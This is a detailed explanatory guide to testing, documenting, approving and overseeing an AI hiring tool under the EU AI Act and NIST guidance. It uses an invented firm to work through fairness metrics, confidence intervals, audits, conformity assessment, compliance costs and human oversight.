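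The extension is easiest to defend for deployers of high-risk systems. The vendor cannot know how its tool will treat a deployer's applicants, and people can lose a job or a loan because of these systems. Checking whether film recommendations differ by ethnicity carries much the same privacy risk but has far less benefit.

He and colleagues, who wrote before legislators adopted Article 4a, designed a way to check for bias without letting the employer see anyone's sensitive data. An independent organisation, such as a research centre, asks applicants for the information. Suppose it codes an applicant's ethnic group as 2. Its software picks a random number, say 7,391, sends the employer 7,393, keeps −7,391 and deletes the original. Nobody can work out the applicant's ethnic group from either number alone. Encryption software can add the two numbers together and calculate results for whole groups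 without showing either side an individual's answer. People who decline get a dummy code, so the employer cannot tell who refused.

In a demonstration, an employment platform ran the system on 1,778,532 applications in about 46 minutes, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. The scheme relies on the two organisations not pooling their numbers, and on enough applicants agreeing to answer. If a random 5% of the invented firm's 10,000 applicants answered, the data would cover 500 people, and only about 25 of them would be in the tool's top 500.

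## Testing the system before release

Once the vendor has trained its model, it must test how well the model ranks applications that were not in its training data. The AI Act lets the provider decide what results count as a pass. But under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, test before release at the latest, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. NIST's framework puts this work under its measure function.

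| What to test | Question for the hiring tool | AI Act | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the top of the list contain enough qualified people? | Articles 9 and 15 | Measure 2.3 and 2.5 |
| Differences between groups | Does the tool overlook qualified people from one group more often? | Article 9, as a risk to fundamental rights | Measure 2.11 |
| Changed inputs | Does an applicant's rank depend on the layout of the CV? | Article 15(4) | Measure 2.5 and 2.6 |
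| Attacks | Can an applicant cheat, or a thief extract other people's data? | Article 15(5) | Measure 2.7 and 2.10 |
| Explanations | Do they help recruiters notice the tool's mistakes? | Article 9, through the Act's transparency duties | Measure 2.9 |

The EU AI Act's preamble, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page, says systems should have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, based on their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but it sets no numerical limits. NIST's *Measure*, a list of suggested actions, also sets none and advises organisations to define their own acceptable limits.

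### Accuracy for the job at hand

The share of predictions that a system gets right, which vendors like to advertise, means little on its own. If 40% of applicants are qualified, a program that rejects everybody is right 60% of the time. The invented firm's recruiters read only the top 500 applications, so they need to know how many of those 500 people are qualified.

The firm can find out by asking recruiters to judge all 500 without seeing the scores, which takes each recruiter about 42 hours. Its stopping rules already set the pass mark at a minimum of 300. The preamble also refers to the state of the art, which suggests comparing the result with those of rival tools. If they regularly find 400, a vendor will find it hard to argue that 310 is appropriate.

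Some tools also show a probability, such as "80% likely to be qualified". About 80 of every 100 applicants with that score should then be qualified, a property called calibration. If only 60 are, recruiters will trust the tool too much, even if it ranks applicants correctly.

Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the accuracy metric in the instructions for use. A buyer should also ask which applications the vendor tested on, because the choice of test data can make a tool look much more accurate than it is.

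### Test data that resemble the training data

The easiest test is to set aside a random tenth of the vendor's 50,000 applications and train on the rest. This would only measure how well the tool works for the vendor's existing customers, because the 5,000 test applications come from the same seven companies and the same years as the training data. Someone who applied to three of the companies may even appear in both sets.

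*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends two harder tests for hospital systems, which suit hiring equally well. One is to train on older data and test on recent data, and the other is to train at one institution and test at another. For the second test, the vendor could train on six companies and test on the seventh, repeating this until it has tested on each company. It should publish the worst result as well as the average, since a new customer might resemble the company with the worst result.

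The best test would use the firm's own applications, because NIST wants developers to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. The firm should keep these applications from the vendor until the test, or they could end up in the training data. NIST is applying a similar idea to AI models in general. Its new platform will grade them on exclusive data in selected areas, Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

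Even with good test data, an average can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose the tool gets 900 of 1,000 test applications right (90%). It could be right for 874 of the 950 applicants with domestic degrees (92%) but only 26 of the 50 with foreign degrees (52%), little better than chance. The same thing happened with parents in Amsterdam. NIST suggests breaking results down by characteristics such as age, disability and region, and looking for clusters of harmful failures.

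### Changed inputs and attacks

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. The tests for both are also similar. Testers change the input and record how much the output changes, but in a security test they look for the change that does the most damage.

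To test for accidents, the vendor could put 200 CVs into a different layout, replace "managed" with "led" and leave optional fields empty. The applicants' qualifications stay the same, so their ranks should hardly move. The vendor might decide beforehand that no more than 2% of those in the top 500 may drop out of it. The vendor should also test the tool with files it cannot read. If the tool puts an unreadable CV in 10,000th place, the failure is serious because nobody will notice it. Article 15 mentions backup plans, and a simple one here is to send such files to a recruiter.

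For attacks, Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft from NIST, offers a classification by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the life cycle. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December and describes the draft as focused on AI agents, which need further tests of their own. Three of the attacks it covers would look like this in hiring:

- **Evasion:** an applicant hides a list of ideal qualifications in white text on a white page.
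- **Data poisoning:** somebody submits thousands of fake applications, which the vendor later uses for training.
- **Privacy breach:** somebody sends the tool many carefully chosen CVs to work out whose applications it learned from.

The vendor can test the first by adding hidden text to 100 applications from unqualified people and counting how many reach the top 500. If none do, that trick probably works less than about 3% of the time, but applicants can try others that the test doesn't cover. It is unclear whether an applicant counts as an "unauthorised" third party, since the firm invited the application. The vendor should run the test anyway, because a tool that hidden text can manipulate is unreliable whichever paragraph applies.

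The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amendments, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. The provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust.

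### Whether explanations help anyone

Suppose the tool tells a recruiter that it ranked an applicant 212th mainly because of eight years' experience in payroll. Bakumenko and colleagues describe several checks on whether such an explanation reflects what the model did:

- Remove the payroll experience from the CV. If the rank barely changes, the explanation was wrong.
- Make a trivial change to the CV. The explanation should stay much the same.
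- Change the model's parameters or its training data. If the explanations stay the same, they have little to do with the model.

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still be useless to the person reading it, and Bakumenko and colleagues stress that the checks do not replace user studies. Methods for those studies are less settled. Kowald, Scher and colleagues reviewed 183 publications in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (2024) and concluded that testers can use established metrics for technical qualities such as robustness but often need more nuanced methods for human-centred ones.

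The firm could run a small study itself. It would give 40 recruiters the same 50 applications, ten of which the tool has ranked badly wrong, and show explanations of the rankings to half the recruiters. It would then count how many of the ten mistakes each recruiter catches and how many of the 40 good rankings each one overrules. If recruiters who see explanations catch four mistakes on average instead of three but overrule twice as many good rankings, the explanations have probably made their decisions worse overall. A satisfaction survey would not reveal this, because people may like an explanation that misleads them.

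Explanations for applicants need a different test, because applicants want to know whether the tool got something wrong about them. The firm could plant an error, such as a missing degree, and see how many volunteers spot it from the explanation they receive.

### The impact ratio and its uncertainty

The firm's own fairness requirement compares qualified applicants from each group, so somebody has to judge who is qualified. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. It is easier to calculate because nobody has to judge qualifications, but it is also cruder.

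Suppose the vendor tests the tool on 1,000 applications and counts everyone above a certain score as selected. The tool selects 132 of 600 people from group A (22%) and 68 of 400 from group B (17%):

Impact ratio = (68 ÷ 400) ÷ (132 ÷ 600) = 0.17 ÷ 0.22 = 0.77

This is below 0.8, the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb. To see how much chance could matter, the tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. The usual formula works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

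s = √(1/68 − 1/400 + 1/132 − 1/600) ≈ 0.135

The interval runs from 0.77 × e^(−1.96s) to 0.77 × e^(1.96s), or from about 0.59 to 1.01.

The test is therefore inconclusive, because the results fit both a tool that selects people from group B at three-fifths of group A's rate and one that selects from both groups at the same rate. A careful tester reports the counts, the ratio and the interval, and asks for more data. By the same formula, the firm's earlier result of 64% for qualified applicants has an interval of roughly 43% to 96%.

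More data narrows the interval, but slowly. If a full year's 10,000 applications gave the same two selection rates, the interval would be 0.71 to 0.84. The firm would then know that the tool selects people from group B at a lower rate, but not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. Settling that would take about 58,000 applications, or nearly six years' worth.

The cutoff also matters. The vendor's test selected 20% of applicants, whereas the firm's recruiters read only the top 5%. Suppose a 5% cutoff selects 33 people from group A and 17 from group B. The ratio is still 0.77, but the interval now runs from 0.44 to 1.37.

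### Choosing the pass mark before the test

A pass mark for a result like this needs a number and a rule for dealing with uncertainty. Three possible rules give different verdicts on the same 1,000 applications:

| Rule | Verdict on 0.77 (0.59 to 1.01) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if the ratio is at least 0.8 | Fail | Ignores chance |
| Fail only if the whole interval is below 0.8 | Pass | Gives the vendor the benefit of the doubt |
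| Pass only if the whole interval is above 0.8 | Fail | Gives applicants the benefit of the doubt |

The first rule is simple but unreliable at this sample size. A tool whose true ratio is 0.77 would pass about 40% of the time, and one whose true ratio is 1 would fail about one time in twelve. The second encourages vendors to test as few applications as possible, because a tiny sample gives an interval so wide that almost no tool fails. The third requires vendors to test a large enough sample, but the number can be reasonable. A tool with a measured ratio of 0.95 would pass with about 2,200 applications. The third rule also seems closest to the "probabilistic" threshold in Article 9, although the Act does not define the term.

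The vendor has to pick a rule before seeing the results. Otherwise it can look for a test that its tool passes. Under the first rule, a tool with a true ratio of 0.77 has about a 78% chance of passing at least once if the vendor tries three fresh samples. The vendor could also try several cutoffs and report the one with the best ratio. A dated test plan makes this harder, provided the vendor reports every test it ran.

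### Where four-fifths comes from

American federal agencies adopted the rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the law firm Seyfarth dates to 1978 and describes as a framework for assessing hiring tests and their unequal effects. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Such a rate prompts a closer look, but an employer can still defend a test by showing that the job requires it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

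The rule may soon lose its official backing. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* argues that the guidelines pressed employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability for unequal results. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders reply that Supreme Court decisions over many years have found no such conflict, and that the opinion relies heavily on one justice's solo concurrence.

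According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. This would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) advise employers to keep analysing their results for adverse impact.

That seems right, because the ratio is a useful warning whatever its legal status. The 0.8 figure is harder to defend, and a European vendor that adopts it has to explain why a gap of one-fifth is acceptable for its tool.

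### What New York's published audits contain

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply. Enforcement has been weak, but the published audits are a rare public record of how companies test hiring tools.

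The results look better when one counts individual ratios than when one counts audits with any low ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that nearly all the audits it examined reported ratios above 0.8. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, collected 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the earlier study had 386 ratios from 13 reports, about 30 in each, and 96% exceeded 0.8. The more ratios an audit contains, the more likely it is that at least one will be low by chance, especially when some cover very small groups. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so those with bad results may be missing from the data.

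Data quality is a bigger problem. Employers may use artificial "test data" if they lack enough real results, and 16% of the audit reports were based on it. At least one auditor used a random number generator to score invented applicants. Such an audit will usually find the groups roughly equal, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. If the invented test had 100 more applicants of unknown group, all counted in group B, that group's selection rate could be anywhere from 68 of 500 to 168 of 500, and the ratio anywhere from 0.62 to 1.53. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below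 0.8, compared with 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The exemption avoids unreliable results, such as a ratio based on 19 people in a sample of 1,000. But it also gives vendors no reason to combine data from several years or customers, which could produce a usable ratio.

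Even a careful audit may measure the wrong thing. For tools that score applicants, New York requires audits to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a firm receives 6,000 applications from group A and 4,000 from group B, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio between the two shares is then a perfect 1. But if recruiters read only the 500 applications with the highest scores, those could include 360 from group A (6%) and 140 from group B (3.5%), a ratio of 0.58.

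### Why fairness measures conflict

A tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, so better data would not settle which measure to use. This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people higher-risk about twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

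Both could be right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no risk score can satisfy three common fairness conditions at once unless the groups have the same underlying rates or the score predicts perfectly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed the conflict for yes-or-no decisions with a short formula. In hiring terms, three measures are involved:

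- **Precision:** the share of selected people who are qualified.
- **Detection rate:** the share of qualified people whom the tool selects.
- **False positive rate:** the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects.

If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

False positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection rate

Earlier examples assumed that 40% of each group was qualified, in which case there is no conflict. Now suppose that 30% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, and that the tool has a precision of 60% and a detection rate of 70% for both. With 600 applicants from each group, the numbers are:

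| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 120 |
| Unqualified | 420 | 480 |
| Selected and qualified | 126 | 84 |
| Selected but unqualified | 84 | 56 |
| Precision | 126 of 210 (60%) | 84 of 140 (60%) |
| Detection rate | 126 of 180 (70%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 84 of 420 (20%) | 56 of 480 (about 12%) |

An unqualified person from group A is far more likely to get a recruiter's attention than one from group B. The tool also selects 35% of group A and 23% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67, which breaks the four-fifths rule. It would have to select 40 more unqualified people from group B to raise that group's false positive rate to 20% at the same detection rate. Precision for group B would then fall to 47%.

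The conflict between measures doesn't mean that fair algorithms are impossible. Human recruiters face the same conflict, and it shrinks as the groups' rates get closer. The rates may also be misleading because they depend on the job's criteria, so the firm should check those criteria before it argues about measures.

### Choosing a measure and recording the choice

Testers can sensibly choose a measure by asking which mistake hurts people most. In hiring, that is probably overlooking a qualified person, so the firm should compare detection rates. In Amsterdam's welfare project, the worst mistake was investigating an innocent person, and the city reasonably compared wrongful flags. The people at risk should have a say, because a developer and an applicant may rank the mistakes differently.

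The team also has to consider how it would close a gap. Giving each group its own cutoff can equalise detection rates, but it treats two people with the same score differently because of their group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from doing this by race or sex, and European discrimination law can also make it risky. Better data or better job criteria are safer remedies.

NIST recommends recording the metrics that a team considered but did not use, as well as its reasons for choosing the others. The invented firm's record might look like this:

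| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Worst mistake | Recruiters never read a qualified person's application |
| Chosen measure | Share of qualified applicants from each group who reach the top 500 |
| Pass mark | The lower share is at least 80% of the higher; if the interval includes 80%, judge another 2,000 applications before deciding |
| Measures considered but not used to decide | Impact ratio, because it ignores qualifications; equal false positive rates, because closing that gap could mean selecting more unqualified people. The test report includes both |
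| Objections | Two applicants' representatives wanted 90%; the head of recruitment replied in writing |
| Approval | Head of recruitment, 3 March; testing began on 10 March |

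## Documenting the system and approving its release

When testing ends, the invented vendor knows how well its tool ranks applications, but its customers and the authorities do not. The AI Act therefore requires several things to exist on the day of release. For a hiring tool released after 2 December 2027, they are:

| Item | What it is | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Evidence that the system meets the Act's requirements | Authorities, and a notified body if one takes part |
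| Automatic logs | A record of events while the system runs | Deployer, provider and anyone investigating a complaint |
| Instructions for use | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight and upkeep | Deployer |
| Quality management system | Written procedures and responsibilities | Provider's staff and authorities |
| Declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the system complies | Authorities and customers |
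| CE mark | A visible sign of the same claim | Customers, importers and distributors |
| Registration | An entry in an EU database | Mainly the public |

### What each item has to contain

Article 11 and Annex IV set the contents of the technical file. An authority must be able to judge the system from it without relying on the developers' memories. The file covers the main design choices and trade-offs, the origin of the data, accuracy for particular groups, and why the chosen metrics suit the system. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. The file also includes a plan for monitoring the system after release. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the Commission's template for that plan is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The vendor must keep the file current and available to authorities for ten years after release.

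Developers must build logging into the system's design, because nobody can recover events that the software didn't record. The Act lists minimum log entries only for remote biometric identification. Other systems must record whatever helps people spot risks, significant changes and faults in operation. For the hiring tool, that could mean the software version, each applicant's score and rank, and whether a recruiter opened the application. The vendor and the firm must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Both should check how long applicants have to bring a discrimination claim, because an applicant may complain after the logs have been deleted.

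Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be clear enough for the deployer to act on. A recruiter can act on "Do not use for engineering jobs, because our data contained only 60 such applications from group B", but not on "Performance may vary". The vendor also has to upload the instructions to the EU database, where applicants can read them, although applicants have no such access to the technical file. For law enforcement and migration systems, the database entry is not public and leaves out the instructions.

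Article 17 lists 13 subjects for the quality management system, including data handling, testing, incident reports and managers' responsibilities. The harmonised standard EN 18286 covers this article.

The declaration gives the signatory's name and function, and the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". The CE mark carries a notified body's number if that body assessed the system. A hiring tool's mark will normally have no number, which means the vendor checked its own product.

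### Lighter paperwork for smaller firms

The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) submit a simplified technical file. The July 2026 amendments extended this to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition. According to the Osborne Clarke copy, the Commission must supply the simplified form and notified bodies must accept it.

The amendments also let all SMEs use a simplified quality management system, which only microenterprises could do before. The European Parliament and Council wanted to make compliance easier for more innovators. The Commission must write guidelines on which elements a company may simplify.

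A vendor with 20 employees can use simpler paperwork, but its product must meet the same requirements as a larger vendor's. It still has to check its data, test its tool, build in logs and write full instructions.

### The conformity assessment, step by step

Most providers of Annex III systems, including hiring tools, assess themselves through a procedure that the Act calls internal control. The vendor has to:

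1. verify that its quality management system meets Article 17;
2. examine the technical file and judge whether the tool meets each of the Act's requirements;
3. verify that the way it designed the tool, and the way it will monitor it, match the file;
4. sign the declaration of conformity;
5. add the CE mark;
6. register itself and the tool.

The third step is easy to neglect. If, according to the file, two people judged 6,000 applications without seeing the old hiring decisions, someone should check the records to confirm this. The Act does not require that person to be independent of the developers, but it would be sensible for the vendor to choose someone independent.

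Providers of biometric systems may do their own assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a state has authorised to assess systems. Because standards are lacking, biometric providers are more likely to need outside assessment, while a vendor of hiring systems can do its own assessment with or without standards.

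A notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file. It can have full access to the training and test data where relevant, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. It can examine the model only as a last resort. If the training data do not meet the requirements, it must refuse a certificate, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A provider may not apply to two notified bodies at once.

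AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* predicted that all such systems would need outside assessment. The July amendments clarified that manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead of outside assessment where the product law allows it, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

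### Should vendors mark their own work?

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act follows older product safety law in relying on voluntary standards and conformity assessment, rather than making a public authority approve each high-risk system.

The objection is that this lets firms assess their own work. The vendor of the hiring tool chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the tool has passed, and it loses sales if the tool fails.

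One argument for self-assessment is cost. Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, an unfinished planning document, makes any high-risk system that needs assessment by a notified body an "automatic no-go" for the EU, while self-assessed systems are decided case by case. One company's draft is thin evidence, but it suggests that compulsory outside assessment could keep some products off the market.

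Assessors are also scarce. As of early 2026, no state had formally designated a notified body under the Act, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. If every hiring tool needed an outside assessment, vendors could wait a long time. Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the provider chooses and pays them.

The last and weakest part of the defence is that authorities can inspect later. They can demand the file at any point during the ten years, and a vendor that made a false declaration is still responsible for a system that doesn't comply. But an inspection after release may come too late for thousands of rejected applicants, and an authority needs a reason to inspect this tool rather than another.

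For now, the shortage of assessors seems a decisive reason not to require outside assessment of hiring tools. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess these and other Annex III systems, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether enough assessors exist. Meanwhile, the hiring firm can make its purchase conditional on an outsider repeating the most important test. The Act doesn't entitle customers to the technical file, so the firm should also negotiate access to the test reports before signing.

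### Who decides, and what blocks release

The vendor decides whether to sell the tool, and the firm decides whether to use it. In both companies, the person who signs the approval should have read the test report and have the power to stop the release. A second person, whose bonus or targets do not depend on the launch, should also sign.

Whoever approves the release should treat unmet requirements differently depending on their source. If the tool has no logs or instructions, the vendor has not met a legal requirement, and no manager can waive it. Under Article 46, an authority can let a system onto the market before its assessment is complete, but only for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life. A hiring tool is very unlikely to qualify.

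The firm's own requirements, such as its 80% threshold, allow more discretion. A clear failure should still block release. If a result is inconclusive, the firm should treat the requirement as unmet, but it can grant an exception if it can limit the possible harm. The exception needs a reason, conditions, an owner and an expiry date. When it expires, the tool should shut off by default, so that the exception doesn't become permanent because a busy manager failed to act.

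The firm's decision might look like this, with invented figures:

> **Decision on the ranking tool, version 2.1**
>
> **Accuracy: passed.** Recruiters judged 340 of the top 500 applicants qualified. Our minimum is 300.
>
> **Group comparison: inconclusive.** We judged 4,000 applications, including the extra 2,000 that our test plan required. The tool put 88 of 960 qualified applicants from group A in the top 500 (9.2%), and 48 of 640 from group B (7.5%). The lower share is 82% of the higher, with an interval of 58% to 115%. Our minimum is 80%.
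>
> **Decision:** We do not approve full use. We approve limited use from 1 June to 30 November. Recruiters will take half their reading list from the top of the ranking and draw the other half at random from everyone else.
>
> **Reason:** The tool finds far more qualified people than reading at random, and the random half gives everyone else a chance of a human reader.
>
> **Conditions:** Recruiters judge each application without seeing its score or the applicant's group. The vendor makes its one permitted attempt to improve results for group B by 31 August, and we then test again.
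>
> **Expiry:** The tool goes off on 30 November unless we sign a new decision based on new results. Nobody may extend this one.
>
> **Signed, 20 May:** Head of recruitment; head of compliance

With this compromise, the recruiters will find roughly 270 qualified people for every 500 applications they read, compared with 340 using the tool alone and 200 reading at random. They will find fewer than with the tool alone, but the random half will show how many qualified people from each group the tool is missing.

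The firm can't simply keep testing until the result is clear. If the measured figure stayed at 82%, the firm would have to judge about 900,000 applications, or 90 years' worth, before the whole interval was above 80%. It needs a tool that treats group B better, or an open discussion about how much uncertainty it will accept.

### Model cards

A model card is the voluntary, public counterpart to the technical file, which is compulsory and confidential. It is a short document that describes a model's purpose, test results and limitations. A datasheet serves the same role for a dataset. Developers often publish a model card when they share a model on Hugging Face.

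Many of these cards are mostly empty. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the tool found 19.5% of the model-card information it looked for, and even the best-documented model had only half. About 39% of the models named a dataset. These figures could be too low, because the tool may have missed some information written in ordinary prose.

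Studies of smaller samples show more clearly what model cards leave out. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used a keyword search on 18 models' cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. That is better, but these were among the most downloaded or most liked models, and a third still had no such section.

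Software can help write the documentation, but it can't supply missing facts. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that a language model left considerably more sections empty when it did not have the research paper about the model it was describing. If the limitations section is empty, a buyer should treat the system's limitations as unknown.

### What compliance costs

Most published cost estimates are based on a study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. DataGuidance summarises the study's main result as a cost of about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. This covers work on data, records, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

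A new quality management system costs far more, at €193,000 to €330,000 plus €71,400 a year for upkeep, according to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A vendor that already has a system might spend €30,000 in the first year, while a vendor without one might spend €223,000 to €360,000 before upkeep.

The estimates differ largely because only some include the cost of a quality management system. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Ben Mueller, who wrote that estimate, included the system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI already had one. That may be true of a medical device manufacturer, but it is less likely to be true of a start-up that makes hiring software.

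The Center's estimate for the whole economy is more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objects that the Center seems to have applied the 17% to all AI spending, although only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. The 17% is also based on a company that does none of the required work already, but most companies would test a product's accuracy even without a law.

The official figures may still be too low. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, asked why they left out legal advice, consultants and companies' own staff time. Bauer Group counts staff time, and expects self-assessment to take 268 to 536 hours and cost €32,000 to €64,000, plus €12,000 to €25,000 a year. It expects the notified-body route to cost at least €48,000 to €96,000, plus €19,000 to €38,000 a year and the assessor's fee.

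These are all forecasts, and the CEPS figures are for the 2021 proposal, not the law as amended. They suggest that buying will often be cheaper than building, because a vendor with 50 customers can spread €360,000 across them at €7,200 each, while a firm that builds its own tool has to pay the whole amount.

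## Using the system under human oversight

The invented firm has approved limited use of its ranking tool from 1 June. From then on, the firm does most of the work as deployer, though that work depends partly on what the vendor built into the tool. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the deployer's duties, and Article 14 covers the design that makes oversight possible. Both apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

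### The deployer's duties in working order

Going by Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the firm could work through Article 26 like this:

1. Follow the instructions for use. If they exclude engineering jobs, somebody has to stop colleagues from running engineering applications through the tool.
2. Appoint overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to overrule a score doesn't have the authority.
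3. Check the input data that the firm controls, which must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The vendor chose the training data, but the firm designs the application form. If the form cuts off CVs after two pages, the tool will underrate people with long careers.
4. Before first use, tell workers' representatives and any workers whom the tool will affect, such as employees who apply for internal vacancies.
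5. Tell applicants that the firm is using the tool on them.
6. Monitor how the tool works, and keep the logs under the firm's control for at least six months.
7. Suspend use if there is reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The firm must also inform the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

A public body also has to check that a high-risk system is in the EU database before using it, because it may not use one that is missing.

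The threshold for suspension is fairly low, since the firm needs only a reason to consider that a risk may exist. It should decide in advance how its recruiters will work without the tool. Here they could go back to reading 500 applications at random. A firm with no fallback will be tempted to keep using a suspect tool because it still has vacancies to fill.

### What applicants can ask for

Article 26 doesn't prescribe wording for the notice to applicants. In the invented case, a useful notice might read: "Software ranks all applications. Our recruiters read about 500 of 10,000, half from the top of the ranking and half chosen at random. You can write to this address to ask how the ranking affected your application." The Act requires only the gist of the first sentence, although data protection law may require more.

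Article 86 adds a right to an explanation, which applies to most Annex III systems. People have this right when a deployer bases a decision on the output of such a system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

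Suppose an applicant asks why they were rejected, and the firm replies that the tool ranked the application 4,212th, mainly because it found no payroll experience, and that no recruiter read it. The applicant can then point out that the payroll experience was in the right-hand column of the CV. A reply such as "We had many strong candidates" would have hidden the mistake. The firm might argue that it made no decision about the applicant because nobody opened the application, but this argument seems weak because the ranking is the reason nobody opened it.

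Legislators postponed the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk, but not Article 86. The right it grants may have legally existed since August 2026, although an applicant probably could not use it before December 2027.

### Training the staff

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council softened the general duty to train staff about AI, explaining that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. They also called AI literacy a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations. Companies that already train their staff may treat it as one, but the old duty mattered most for companies that don't.

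The change makes less difference to the hiring firm, because Article 26 separately requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained. A general course on AI would probably not be enough. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests running exercises based on known failures and periodically testing how well staff decide without the system. It also recommends reviewing the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

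### What the provider has to build in

Recruiters cannot overrule a score if the software has no way of recording their decision. Article 14 therefore requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things:

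| What the overseer must be able to do | What the vendor could build into the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | A warning when the job is unlike any in the training data |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much | A screen that asks for the recruiter's own judgement before it shows the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of being qualified |
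| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that moves an applicant up or down, with a box for the reason |
| Interrupt the system | A stop control that returns recruiters to an unranked list |

The tendency in the second row is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes responsibility for it as asymmetric between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable the recruiters to be aware of the bias, and could try to do so with one paragraph in the manual. Whether the recruiters resist the bias depends on their firm's training, deadlines and managers.

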